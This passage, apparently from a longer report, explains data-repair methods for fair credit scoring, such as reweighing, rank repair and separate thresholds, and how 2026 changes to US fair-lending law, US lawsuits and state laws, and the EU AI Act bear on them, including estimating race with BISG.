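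More often, the features only partly reveal the group, and the method favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired people based only on work experience. Men had more experience on average, and women had longer hair. A method that equalized hiring rates without sex as an input favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

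Reweighing can have a similar effect in lending. In the earlier example with two income levels, it lowers the predicted chance of repayment to 82% for everyone with a high income, including 100 members of B, and raises it for everyone with a low income, including 150 members of A. A lender that earns 10 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default needs an 83% chance of repayment to break even. Unless it lowered its threshold, the repair meant to help B would lead it to start refusing B's safest applicants.

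Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate thresholds are at least as accurate as any method that hides the group, if both approve the same share of each group. Suppose a lender wants to approve 250 of B's 400 applicants. If it knows each applicant's group, it can pick the 250 most likely to repay. A rule that chooses partly by postcode will usually leave out some of those 250 and approve riskier people instead. The same holds for profit if every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default costs the same amount.

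Their test on real applications found a small difference between two methods at equal accuracy. They used about 9,000 applications to a US master's program in computer science and changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject". A method that hid the applicants' sex raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Of the 43 students who lost their places, five were women. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with less than 1% further loss of accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that hiding sex in this way rewards applicants for choosing subfields that already attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalizes those who choose machine learning.

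The test on the Taiwanese card data is less useful because the positive outcome in these data is default, so the method was set up to equalize the shares of women and men flagged as likely defaulters. The original model already flagged a smaller share of women, and closing that gap would not have helped them get credit. The method lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and moved the ratio between the women's and men's shares from 88% to 85%. All these tests used a method that acts during training, so they do not measure how much harm reweighing does.

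There are two main replies. First, the proof assumes the lender knows everyone's true chance of repayment, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve with limited or unrepresentative data. Second, the law may forbid the lender from using separate thresholds. In that case, their accuracy is only a benchmark, and the lender has to choose between a repair that hides group membership and no repair.

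Lipton and colleagues note that methods that hide the group fit well with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that 2009 case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters had qualified. But it left employers free to consider, before anyone takes an exam, how to make it fair to all races. Reweighing old loans is like designing the exam, while changing each applicant's income by race is like changing the results. The analogy is limited because *Ricci* concerned employment, and the Court did not consider a model trained to produce particular approval rates.

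### US law in December 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

ECOA makes an exception that lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but an elderly applicant's age must not count against them. Regulation B defines "elderly" as 62 or older. Several studies of data repair compare borrowers under 25 with everyone else. Rank repair between those groups would usually lower the recorded incomes of older applicants, including those 62 or older, so it could break the rule on elderly applicants.

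The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is stricter about race and sex: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." That appears to rule out rank repair by race or sex, because the applicant's group helps determine the score. It also appears to rule out separate thresholds.

The biggest change in the 2026 rule concerns disparate impact, harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. Regulation B had recognized this kind of discrimination since 1977 through its "effects test". Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate, unless its practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well.

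The effects test gave lenders a direct reason to repair their data. If reweighing greatly narrowed a gap and lowered AUC by about one point, a regulator could argue that the repaired model was the less harmful way to meet the same need. ECOA no longer recognizes the effects test under the new rule, which Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) dates to July 21, 2026.

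The CFPB reasons that ECOA, unlike some other civil rights laws, does not mention the effects of a practice. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider effects, and decades of agency practice. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. The few appeals courts that have considered it either accepted disparate-impact claims with little analysis or assumed that ECOA allows them.

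The new commentary may also make repair riskier. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that reweighs its data by race to approve more Black applicants intends to advantage a group. A White applicant who was refused could argue that the repaired model uses postcode as a proxy for race. The lender could reply that it corrected biased records and then applied the same rule to everyone. The commentary does not mention training data, so a court would have to decide.

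Lenders have also lost most of their clearest legal way to consider race or sex. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The CFPB now bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for programs they design themselves. The ban does not cover nonprofit programs or those that federal or state law authorizes. On August 25, 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a statement that had encouraged lenders to create special purpose credit programs (NCUA, *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, 2026).

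The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against some lenders, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims on August 7, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still pursue intentional discrimination. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race. A repair that aims for equal approval rates between races comes close to what the FTC criticizes.

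The statement also lists the 80 percent rule among "suspect methodologies". The rule comes from federal agencies' 1978 hiring guidelines, and ECOA contains no such number. A lender that raises its approval ratio from 0.73 to 0.83 could therefore still be violating the law, and a ratio below 0.8 is not automatically a violation.

### Lawsuits and state laws

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the plaintiffs include BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to lenders, and the software company SolasAI.

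The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, on October 29. It challenges the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer's organization, the National Consumer Law Center, helps represent the plaintiffs.

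If the plaintiffs win, the old reason to repair data could return. ECOA protects lenders that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but that protection does not extend to other laws. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to look for a model that narrows gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy.

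State laws add to the uncertainty. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported on September 3 that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. Lenders there need to check what the governor did with the bill, since it may not have become law.

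Federal agencies now give a lender that makes only credit card or personal loans less reason to repair its data and more reason to worry about doing so. The safest changes are probably ones that don't require a protected attribute, such as correcting errors in default records or adding rent payments for people with thin credit files. Reweighing by race or sex is riskier, and rank repair is the riskiest.

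### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of such systems must check their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it. The act as adopted also lets them process sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet several conditions:

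- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and nobody passes the data to another organization.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

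These conditions suit reweighing much better than rank repair. With reweighing, a lender can calculate the weights, train the model and then delete the sensitive column, although it would need new data to check the model later. Rank repair by ethnicity would require every applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender used the model. The conditions do not apply to age and sex, because the EU does not class them as special category data, but ordinary data protection law does.

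Permission to process the data does not allow a lender to treat applicants differently. Separate EU directives ban racial and sex discrimination in services such as lending, including indirect discrimination that the lender cannot justify. European lenders therefore have a legal reason to reduce unjustified gaps by race or sex. An amendment has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk credit scoring until December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

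### When the lender does not know the group

Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except for certain home loans, where they must request this information for monitoring. Other lenders that want to measure a gap usually have to estimate these attributes. They can often guess sex from a first name. For race, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address:

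P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that 0.2% of B's members and 0.1% of A's live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.0008 for B and 0.0006 for A. The applicant's chance of belonging to B is 0.0008 divided by the sum of the two products, or about 57%. A lender that assigns everyone above 50% to B would misclassify about 43% of applicants with this surname and neighbourhood.

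These errors make a repair less effective and hide the gap that remains. Suppose the lender in the running example mistakenly assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The recorded repayment rates are then 77% for A and 65% for B, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Reweighing closes the recorded gap, but the weighted rates for people's real groups are still 77% and 64%, a gap of 13 points. The lender will miss this gap if it checks the repair using the same group estimates.

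Errors that are related to income can instead make the repayment gap look larger. A lender that infers group from address is most likely to misclassify members of B who live in wealthier, mostly A neighbourhoods. Suppose it wrongly assigns 80 high-income members of B to A, and 64 of them repaid. B's recorded repayment rate falls to 55% while A's stays at 80%, making the recorded gap 25 points. Reweighing then gives those 64 repayers a weight of 0.9 instead of more than 1, so B's safest borrowers count for less.

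In rank repair, a wrong estimate of an applicant's group can change the decision on that applicant's loan. If the lender mistakes the member of B who earns 44,000 dollars for a member of A, it refuses a loan that it should have approved. An estimate of race from surname and address, used for this purpose, would also be a proxy designed to treat groups differently, which the new commentary on Regulation B forbids.

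Using the probabilities directly, so that a borrower counts as 57% B and 43% A, avoids an arbitrary cut-off but still blends the groups. A better check is to compare the estimates with a sample of people who have stated their race or sex, and to test whether the errors are related to income and repayment. Even this may carry legal risk. The CFPB declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and the FTC cites criticism that BISG has high error rates for racial minorities. When judging creditworthiness, lenders also may not use information that Regulation B allows only for self-testing, and it is unclear whether using it to calculate training weights would break this rule.
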